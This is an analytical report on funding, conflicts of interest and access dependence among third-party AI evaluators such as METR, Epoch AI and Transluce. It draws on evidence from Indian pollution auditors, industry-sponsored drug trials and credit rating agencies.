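The fund would choose and pay the assessors. A developer that disliked a finding couldn't punish the assessor by cancelling its fee, and a lenient assessor couldn't count on being hired again. Researchers have tested a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in India. Assessors would also rotate between developers after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

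Rotation limits cosy relationships, but it has drawbacks in a field with so few evaluators. If only four organisations were qualified to assess a developer and each served for three years, the first would return after nine years away. Each new evaluator would also need time to learn how the company works.

A large contributor could still put pressure on the fund as a whole. If one developer supplied $50 million of a $150 million fund, its departure would remove a third of the money. Payment is voluntary under the plan, so the developers with the most to hide could leave or refuse to join.

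### Who would appoint the evaluators

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would therefore appoint the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie give no separate procedure for dismissing an evaluator during an assessment, but the nonprofit would presumably have that power too, since it would hold the contracts.

The plan doesn't specify its most important detail, who would appoint the nonprofit's board. If developers filled most of the seats, they would choose their evaluators collectively instead of individually. That would still stop one company from picking a friendly evaluator, but it wouldn't help with a finding that embarrassed the whole industry. The board could also exclude difficult evaluators without dismissing anyone, by writing eligibility rules they couldn't meet.

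Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring together the founding members of a new fund and provide its first money, possibly by expanding the Forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays for research. They don't propose that the Forum run the new fund. They cite as a precedent the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit that initially operated the AI Safety Fund. Because that arrangement was only initial, the new fund's founding documents would have to make such a separation permanent.

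The Forum is poorly placed to do the job itself because its members are the developers under assessment. Its report on third-party assessment leaves the timing to developers and would have them provide "only the minimum information necessary". It also allows open-ended assessments, in which assessors choose their own methods, to involve a developer's own staff if they are independent enough of the teams that did the original testing. This is reasonable for a company's internal checks, but a fund run on the same principles could count a developer's employees as its outside evaluators.

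The Forum agrees that assessors need sustainable funding, although it doesn't propose a shared fund. It could usefully collect the money, provided it had no say in appointing the board or choosing evaluators.

Governments could make the payments compulsory and appoint the board. The United States does something similar in accounting. Listed companies and brokers must pay a levy for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members. No company can cut off the money because it dislikes an inspection. But in June 2021, less than five months after a new president took office, the commission removed the board's chair. An AI fund could reduce the risk of such removals by having several governments each appoint a minority of its board, for fixed terms that no government could end early without cause.

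## Does payment by the scored party change the score?

A pooled fund for AI evaluations is worth setting up only if evaluators go easier on the companies that pay them directly. There is little evidence on this from AI, but researchers have measured it in other fields, and the most thorough experiment studied pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to send its regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Auditors need recertification every two years and can lose their licence for a false report. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

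*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories and worked with the regulator to change their audit rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. Teams from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

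Near the end of the second year, the college teams made the same surprise visits to a sample of factories still under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported only 7% of factories over the limit, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. Many of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

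| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the 39% in the table shows that some auditors were still misreporting. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories the researchers assigned to it than at those that had hired it. This matters for AI evaluators who ask for trust because of their staff's integrity, since the Gujarat firms' reports changed with the terms of their work even though the firms were the same.

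Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Part of that gap comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, so accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where a bad one was likely to bring a penalty. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

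Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of this came from ending direct payment by the factories. Every factory under the new rules got random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the repeat readings together, and the sample was too small to test each part alone. They argue that each part depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor paid from the pool would still want to please them. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and continue to invent figures. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees couldn't afford to do the work.

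Two comparisons suggest that payment was only part of the cause. The pollution that auditors reported had been declining, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when they began to be paid for accuracy. Under the old rules, auditors also reported more accurately if a college team had recently checked one of their factories. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

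The researchers had also raised the pool's money themselves, whereas an AI fund would hold the developers' money. So an AI fund that copied the pool but not the repeat readings would differ from the Gujarat scheme in two ways, and its supporters couldn't count on an 80% improvement. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the college teams might have begun colluding with auditors if it had run longer. Still, cost would be a poor reason to leave out the repeat readings, since by a tentative estimate the whole package cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

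### Drug trials and the choice of comparison

The auditors in Gujarat wrote down false numbers. Drug companies can get favourable results from trials in which every number is correct.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers. The papers compared studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with studies that had other funding, and covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

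Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the shares among sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%. The reviewers graded the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had too little data to tell whether sponsorship affected the reporting of harms.

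Poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at randomising patients and following them up, and better at blinding (keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Checking these studies against a standard list of methodological faults would have turned up little.

A sponsor can get a good result by comparing its drug with a weak rival. Suppose its drug helps 50% of patients, while one rival helps 55% and another helps 45%. A trial against the second rival will correctly show that the sponsor's drug is better. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other methods that the Cochrane reviewers identified, including the framing of the question, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Readers often can't tell whether a sponsor used any of these methods. *Factors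 Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials comparing statins with other drugs. In that study, 95 articles declared industry funding, but only 20 of those disclosed the sponsor's role.

An AI developer that commissions a comparison can likewise ask for a test against a rival's older model, or for more of the tasks its own model does well. A host can prevent this by choosing the rival models and the tasks itself, whoever pays.

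The Cochrane figures also have an innocent explanation, because companies may simply sponsor trials of better drugs. To account for this, the economist Tamar Oostrom looked at trials that compared the same drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three with other funding. Across trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, estimated that a drug looked 49% more effective when its own maker was involved. Companies did tend to test better drugs and to choose weaker drugs for comparison, but the 49% excludes both effects because it is based on trials that compared the same drugs.

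Most of the gap seems to come from unpublished trials. A trial was less likely to appear in a journal if the sponsor's drug did badly. By Oostrom's rough estimates, including the missing trials would shrink the sponsorship effect by 50% to 90%, depending on how many there were. Differences in dosage, patients and other visible features of the trials explained only about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error was wide. The overall result comes mainly from antidepressants, and for antipsychotics alone the effect was not statistically significant.

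If the company that pays for trials decides which ones doctors see, doctors can get a false picture even when researchers run every trial honestly. A developer that tests many private variants on Arena and releases one makes the same kind of selection. Medicine's main remedy has been registration. In 2005 leading journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, so that others would know if the results never appeared. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after that, though other disclosure rules were tightening at the same time. A scoring host could do the same by publishing a notice of every test before it starts.

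Funding still matters despite registration. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those funded partly by industry. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for all trials, because doctors cite successes more than failures. Mixed funding may also go to different kinds of trial, so the gap between the two figures is weaker evidence than Oostrom's like-for-like comparison.

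### When Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers

The history of credit ratings comes closer to a test of the effect of payment alone. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. S&P kept charging investors until July 1974, when it made the same switch.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why only S&P's changed.

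The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this saved issuers roughly 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) of interest, which was worth about $51,000 a year to an issuer at the time. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the bond was likely to bring in larger fees or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

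*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), another study of the same switch, disputes that the higher ratings were inflated. An issuer may share information with an agency it has hired that it would not give to an outsider. The study reports that where agencies paid by issuers were more optimistic, the companies went on to earn higher profits. After the switch, those agencies' default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies paid by investors.

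This objection is serious, because a score that rises when the scored party starts paying may have become more accurate. The pattern across bonds still looks more like leniency, since S&P gave generous ratings where it stood to gain from doing so. But the pattern isn't conclusive, because the issuers with the most to gain from a better grade were those with lower credit quality, and private information may also have been most useful for judging them. Payment could easily have both brought S&P better information and made it a little more lenient.

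Payment had a modest effect in the bond market compared with the false readings in Gujarat, although the units are too different for an exact ranking. Factories in Gujarat could shop around for a lenient auditor, and drug companies could design the trial and withhold the result. The fee may therefore matter less than the control the payer gets with it. A host that takes a flat fee but chooses its own tests and publishes every result is less likely to be biased by payment than one that charges half as much and lets the developer decide what to release.

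### When reputation keeps a paid judge honest

Rating agencies and Arena's supporters both argue that paid judges stay honest to protect their reputation. The Gujarat data allow a direct test of this, because the repeat readings show which auditors were accurate. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms hired by the factories they audited. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution, on average, than the repeat readings found. The best firms were unbiased, and the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations.

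An auditing firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with only 17 firms this could be chance. Factories that hired the more accurate firm also received 22% fewer costly penalties. The most likely explanation is that cleaner factories hired honest auditors to show the regulator they had little to hide.

Reputation therefore kept some honest auditors in business, but it didn't make auditors honest in general, because dirty factories could hire someone else. In AI, a careful developer might likewise choose a strict evaluator while a careless one chose a lenient evaluator, and both could advertise that they had passed an outside assessment. Readers would have to know the evaluators well enough to tell the difference. The head of Gujarat's regulator said his agency could tell the good auditors from the bad, yet the average audit was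 still poor.

Theory also suggests that reputation has limits. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) shows in its formal model that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only when a large enough share of the agency's income comes from work other than rating complex products. If those products become its main business, the profit from inflating their ratings can exceed the value of its reputation. The economists proposed a different way of paying agencies, which they called "platform-pays".

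The mortgage crisis showed that markets do punish rating agencies for bad ratings, but late. On 21 May 2008, Moody's parent company lost 15% of its market value, or $1.7 billion, after Moody's said it was investigating errors that might have given some securities its top grade. Investors had already bought the securities. An agency also has little reputation to lose when it rates a new kind of product, because nobody yet knows how good those ratings are.

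Reputation should be most effective at keeping a scorer honest when its scores are often tested against outcomes, outsiders can check those outcomes, and it has enough customers to survive losing any one of them. Public leaderboards meet the first condition. Millions of people may use a model within days of its release, and other hosts score it too, so a host that ranked a poor model first would soon look unreliable.

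Small favours are harder to detect, since few users would notice a 20-point lead on Arena. Leaderboards also have many readers but far fewer paying customers. A free leaderboard loses revenue at once if one large developer leaves, but if a thousand readers stop trusting it, it loses none until developers notice and stop paying. Reputation is an even weaker safeguard for new rankings, such as those of how safely AI agents behave, because their hosts have no record in that kind of work.

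A host's concern for its reputation can also distort scores, even when no developer pays it. A column on VoxEU argued that worrying about reputation is not the same as worrying about reliable ratings. If a new leaderboard places a famous model tenth, the result may be right, but many readers will conclude that the test is broken, so the host has a reason to adjust the test until the order looks familiar.

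Reputation offers much less protection for assessments of catastrophic risk. Suppose an evaluator declares 20 models safe enough to release, estimating a 1% chance of disaster for each, when the true chance is 5%. If the risks are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 causes a disaster (0.95^20). An evaluator whose 1% estimates were right would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Neither a clean record after 20 assessments nor a single disaster would therefore be good evidence about an evaluator's skill.

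The other conditions do not hold either. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that loses one client may struggle to replace it. Brundage and colleagues add that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts privately, and that differences in method make assessments hard to compare. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell an evaluator that accepted a narrow scope to please a client from one that had full access.

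Repeat testing could make up for part of this. If a second team re-ran a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, it would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one of five skewed findings (1 − 0.8^5). This would work for a finding such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system, provided the developer kept that version of the model available, but not for the judgment that the overall risk is very low, because nobody can measure that again.

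For such judgments, the incentives of whoever pays matter more. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. They don't recommend any one arrangement, since so few have been tested. An insurer would care only about losses it had to cover, so it would have little reason to pay for a careful study of a disaster that its policy excluded or that would bankrupt it anyway.

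## Do donations cut the tie to AI companies?

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't bill the companies it assesses, so it avoids the problem the Gujarat auditors had. But much of the money donated to AI evaluators comes from people who own shares in AI companies or work for them. Whether donations make an evaluator independent depends on how much of its money comes from such people and what they could do if they disliked a finding.

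### Epoch AI's largest donor

Epoch AI, the nonprofit behind the FrontierMath benchmark, publishes the size of nearly all the large gifts it receives, so outsiders can calculate how much of that money comes from a few donors. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk. The table adds up the gifts Epoch AI lists between June 2022 and October 2026.

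| Donor | Disclosed gifts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Girish Sastry and Carl Shulman | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% |

A single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 accounts for almost half of the total. Without it, Coefficient's share would still be 92%.

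The list leaves out gifts below $70,000 and gives no amount for a Schmidt Sciences grant that paid for a pilot of a new FrontierMath series. These gaps can't change Coefficient's share much. To bring it down to 80%, the missing gifts would have to total about $9.8 million, which would take 140 gifts just under the threshold unless Schmidt Sciences gave millions.

Epoch AI also earns money from contracts. It lists work with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, but gives no amounts and may omit jobs worth less than $30,000. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and ran a small pilot of a new benchmark with Anthropic. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. Developers' fees can therefore help pay for research that compares their models. Before taking a contract, Epoch asks whether it will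 have full editorial independence over what it publishes. That is sensible, but readers would also need the amounts to judge how much Epoch would lose if a developer stopped hiring it.

Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This gives Epoch a small financial interest in good news about AI. If it held $5 million of these stocks and a benchmark result raised their price by 0.1%, it would gain $5,000, which is a weak incentive to cheat. But Epoch doesn't name the companies or the amounts, which it could easily publish.

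Its reliance on Coefficient is a much bigger risk, because one donor's change of mind could end most of its work. Coefficient also funds other test builders, including Princeton University, which received $863,143 for a benchmark of how well AI can do AI research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. Arvind Narayanan, who leads that project, is a prominent sceptic of predictions that superintelligent AI will soon arrive, so Coefficient doesn't fund only people who share its fears. Still, a donor this large has a lot of influence over which abilities researchers measure. If it cares most about AI that speeds up AI research, there will be more tests of that than of whether a chatbot gives good legal advice, even if every published score is accurate.

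### Gifts from developers' employees

Transluce, the nonprofit that chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, takes money that METR would refuse. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of this came as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had never carried out a paid evaluation.

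Donor concentration alone would be misleading. Suppose 20 Anthropic employees each supplied 1.6% of Transluce's revenue. Losing any one of them would do little damage, but most would probably own shares in Anthropic, so a fall in its value would hit most of them at once. They might also react similarly to a report that embarrassed their employer. Transluce doesn't disclose how many employees gave. Some may well have donated because they wanted outsiders to examine their employer more closely, and their gifts gave them no formal say over Transluce's work.

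Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic on Monday with $10 million in shares and donated on Tuesday would not count toward the 32%. METR's ban also refers to employees, so it has the same gap unless METR interprets it more broadly. A rule based on share ownership would cover more of the people with a financial interest than one based on employment.

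Transluce also holds no shares in AI developers and refuses money that would give a funder control over its findings. Nobody who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, including through a spouse or dependant, may evaluate that developer's systems. In each evaluation, Transluce must disclose whether the developer under test, its immediate competitors or their employees have funded Transluce.

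Readers learn more from these percentages than from METR's donor list, which gives no amounts. Publishing them also makes Transluce easier to criticise, which may discourage other evaluators from doing the same.

### The chain from Anthropic's shares to METR

METR refuses gifts from developers' employees, but its critics say that Anthropic's wealth reaches it through intermediaries. They point to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which gave money to RAND, an American research organisation that works with METR.

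In a post calling for a congressional investigation, Bass (2026) said that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Bass valued the shares at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. That growth is plausible, since investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and Gyges described it as a trillion-dollar business, worth about 16 times as much, in September 2026. No public filing yet confirms the larger figure, because private foundations have to list their investments in their tax returns, and returns for 2026 aren't due until 2027.

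The link from Coefficient to METR is the weakest in the chain. Gyges wrote that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges admitted having no proof that Coefficient intended the money for METR, but thought it probably had.

The available records differ from this account. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces Coefficient's description of a $10 million gift to RAND in September 2025. The gift was for three years of RAND's work on Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The description doesn't mention METR.

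METR and RAND collaborate on Canary, but METR's funding for it was separate from Coefficient's $10 million gift to RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR, nearly a year before that gift. METR may benefit when its partner has more money, but these documents don't show RAND passing the gift on to METR. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its funders, but it does name pooled funds, which make it harder to see who originally gave the money.

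Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had earlier given RAND $2.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, who designated it for two initiatives. Outsiders can trace a gift like that only if the recipient chooses to report how it spent the money.

METR probably gets some money from an Anthropic investor, which is a more direct link than the one the critics chose. It receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. METR's list of funders doesn't show how much of its money comes from him.

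Bass went much further, claiming that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and couldn't risk disrupting the company's growth. There is no evidence for the first claim. The second would require METR to depend heavily on donors who own Anthropic shares, but its donors also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and a British government institute. The argument about dependence fits Epoch far better, because Coefficient supplies 96% of Epoch's disclosed donations and Epoch publishes scores for Anthropic's models. Critics have still focused on METR, probably because Dario Amodei had named it as an example of an embedded evaluator.

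### What a donor's shares could change

If Bass's $7.7 billion figure is right, a damaging report that took 1% off Anthropic's value would cost Good Ventures $77 million, which is more than Coefficient has ever given Epoch. A donor that cared only about the size of its assets would have a strong reason to discourage such reports. But this would affect the reports only if the donor pressured the evaluator or the evaluator held back without being asked. No one has produced evidence that either has happened.

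Bak-Coleman expected defenders to answer that some billionaires had moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This is a good answer to the charge of self-enrichment, since donors can't take the profits back out of a charity. But the charity still has more to give when Anthropic prospers, so the evaluators that rely on it can benefit too. Selling the shares and spreading the proceeds across other investments would also solve that problem.

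To show how the arrangement might look to outsiders, Bak-Coleman imagined an oil-funded charity paying environmental inspectors to check BP and Shell. The comparison is fair if the charity's money comes from an investor in BP. Bak-Coleman's other comparison, between Coefficient and the anti-smoking foundation that Philip Morris set up, is misleading because the tobacco company itself funded that foundation. Most people would probably accept inspectors whose donor owned some BP shares, as long as they knew about the shares and the inspectors had other donors.

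Gyges also objected that METR takes free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. METR describes them as "significant" and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as evaluations. If METR would otherwise have bought $2 million worth, getting them free helps its budget as much as a $2 million donation. Gyges is right that this makes METR less financially independent than its refusal of cash suggests. Transluce accepts similar help but promises to disclose it in all research that uses it, so readers can at least take it into account.

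An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still lack full control over what it publishes. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final version and disclosed the arrangement at the top of the page. It could presumably have withheld approval, so Anthropic didn't have final control. But 17 days later the AI Evaluator Forum called for embedded evaluators to keep "full editorial control", and a summary that the developer may edit doesn't meet that standard.

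### Marriages and former colleagues

The critics have better evidence about METR's personal ties than about its funding. Holden Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, which funded the Alignment Research Center, the organisation METR grew out of. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges points out that METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and that several prominent METR employees once held prominent roles at Coefficient. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, spent years working on AI at Open Philanthropy.

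Gyges would extend the accountants' standard to an evaluator's managers, because they control the assessors' careers. An auditor whose boss is close to the client's boss may know which findings would be unwelcome without being told.

Accounting regulators enforce rules about personal ties. In 2016 Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges over two of its partners. One had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer, and the other had become too friendly with another client's finance chief. A METR evaluator who had dated a manager at Anthropic would raise the same problem. Karnofsky's marriage is a more remote tie, since he doesn't run METR and METR no longer belongs to the organisation he funded. It matters mainly if METR's leaders are close to him, which outsiders can't easily find out.

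People also move between the evaluators. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Dattani signed the Forum's letter as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Hedley now runs Guidelight, another member of the Forum.

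None of these moves is improper, and an expert in a new field will naturally have worked for several of its organisations. However, they weaken one of the best protections against a biased evaluator, which is to ask another one. For example, a second opinion from Transluce on a doubtful METR conclusion about Anthropic would be less useful if the same people had helped to build both organisations.

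Defenders reply that the field is small, which explains why an evaluator employs former OpenAI staff but not why any particular person has to assess OpenAI.

### AEF-1's rules on independence

The Forum's AEF-1 standard is the field's main attempt to define which ties evaluators must avoid or disclose. Some of the organisations it applies to helped produce it, since METR contributed to it and Transluce chairs the Forum. Evaluators also assess themselves against its checklist.

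Three of its clauses deal with conflicts of interest:

- Section 2.2 says that the developer under test must not have had "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.
- Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Its checklist asks about shares, and about staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor.

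Bak-Coleman complains that the 19-page standard ignores the long experience of other fields, and compares it with two outside rules. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to competitors when they write medical guidelines. The standard could also be compared with the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals use.

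| Possible conflict | AEF-1's checklist | Rules in medicine and science |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator left the developer last year | No specific question | *PNAS* looks back 48 months |
| An evaluator recently consulted for the developer | No specific question | The medical editors' form asks about consulting fees over 36 months |
| An evaluator is discussing a job with the developer | No specific question | *Nature*'s journals ask about anticipated employment |
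| A competitor owns part of the evaluator | Disclosure | The heart associations let people with ties to a competitor discuss a recommendation but not vote on it |
| An evaluator's sister owns shares in the developer | No specific question | The medical editors recognise personal relationships as a source of conflict |
| A donor owns shares in the developer | No specific question | The medical editors' form asks authors who funded them, but not what their funders own |

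### Recent jobs and job offers

Bak-Coleman's strongest criticism is about employment, because the word "simultaneously" excludes anyone who has already left an AI company or has not yet joined one. Bak-Coleman gives three cases, including those of Tom Cunningham and Luke Hewitt. Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show the earlier job. Cunningham had left OpenAI by September 2025, so the job would remain relevant until 2029 under the 48-month rule. Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its GPT-4o safety report, then co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated the same model.

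The third case comes from METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No", which was literally correct. METR disclosed the talks in its own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source, even though the checklist didn't cover them.

METR arguably had to disclose its job talks, because section 2.4 covers all "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and a possible job with the company under test is an obvious one. The loophole is therefore in the checklist, and the standard is stricter. But the standard's general wording lets each evaluator decide what is relevant, so another evaluator could complete the same checklist without mentioning such talks and claim to have met the standard.

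Disclosure was also a mild response to this conflict. Under American accountants' professional rules, an auditor who is discussing a job with a client has to stop working on that client's audit. METR could have moved the evaluator to other work until the talks ended. If it needed the evaluator's knowledge, it could have given someone else the final say on the findings.

Former employees are a less clear case. Some keep shares or hope to return, while others left after falling out with the company and may judge it too harshly. Readers need to know about the job in both cases, and adding "or within the past four years" to the checklist would be enough.

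### Competitors, relatives and donors

The gap that Bak-Coleman found on competitors comes from section 2.2, which would let OpenAI control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic.

Goodfire, one of the outside assessors OpenAI chose in November 2026, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns those shares, it partly owns a firm that is assessing its closest competitor. OpenAI might reasonably worry about what Anthropic could learn, and readers might wonder whether the investment influenced a harsh verdict. However, the investment doesn't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a small shareholder usually can't dictate findings.

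The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded evaluators are stricter than AEF-1 on this point, because their ban on ownership covers competitors as well as the company under test. They set no minimum size for a holding to count as ownership. The Forum could add the same ban to AEF-1 and set a limit, such as 5% of the shares.

AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant, but not by a sister, which is why Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator gives his shares to his sister before he starts work. The general duty to disclose would probably still apply to such an obvious attempt to avoid the rule. Friendship is harder to write into any rule, and medicine hasn't solved this problem either. The medical editors' guidance mentions personal relationships but leaves authors to decide which ones matter.

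AEF-1 also lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies private. Bak-Coleman wants those stakes disclosed, which is more than medical journals ask. The stricter request is reasonable because one donor can supply nearly all of an AI evaluator's donations, whereas many medical researchers can turn to governments and universities. Evaluators could ask any donor that provides more than a tenth of their income to disclose its holdings in AI developers. For Epoch, that would probably mean asking only Coefficient.

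Even with better questions on the checklist, evaluators would still be checking their own answers. A medical journal's editor can reject a paper whose author hid a conflict of interest, but no one independent reviews a self-completed checklist. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost little compared with METR's payroll and would answer critics better than another policy written by METR.

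Stricter rules could leave evaluators short of staff. Suppose an evaluator has 12 people capable of assessing Anthropic and needs six. If four have close ties to Anthropic, it can still fill the team from the other eight. But if ties to competitors also disqualify people, and half of those eight once worked for OpenAI or Google, only four remain.

The evaluator could avoid this problem by following the heart associations' rule. The former OpenAI and Google staff could help with the tests and explain how such systems work, while the four people without ties decided the report's conclusions. The evaluator would keep its team of six, and readers would know that nobody who decided the conclusions had recently worked for the company or its competitors.

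## Does dependence on access matter more than money?

An evaluator could satisfy every rule on donors and personal ties and still need a developer's permission to do its work. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but only Anthropic can let it read Anthropic's internal documents, interview Anthropic's staff or see scores for the company's unreleased models. Money is easier to replace than access. A new donor can pay the same salaries, but access to Google's records doesn't help an evaluator assess Anthropic.

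Free tokens for a released model are closer to money than to access. If a developer stopped providing them, METR could pay to use the model like any other customer. It couldn't buy access to an unreleased model or an interview with the people who trained it.

### What a developer can withhold

A developer first decides which evaluators get access. Anthropic chose METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and said in October 2026 that it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. A developer that admits only evaluators it expects to be sympathetic never has to threaten them with losing access.

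The developer also decides how long evaluators stay and what they see. An evaluator with only a few weeks will probably study records the company already keeps, because new experiments take longer to design and run. The developer may also have a say over the text before publication. In 2026 METR worked with Anthropic under agreements that variously let the company veto a review, edit a summary and redact a report.

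The developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite criticizing the company. It published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report on 8 May, and by 12 August its staff were working inside the company with much deeper access than before.

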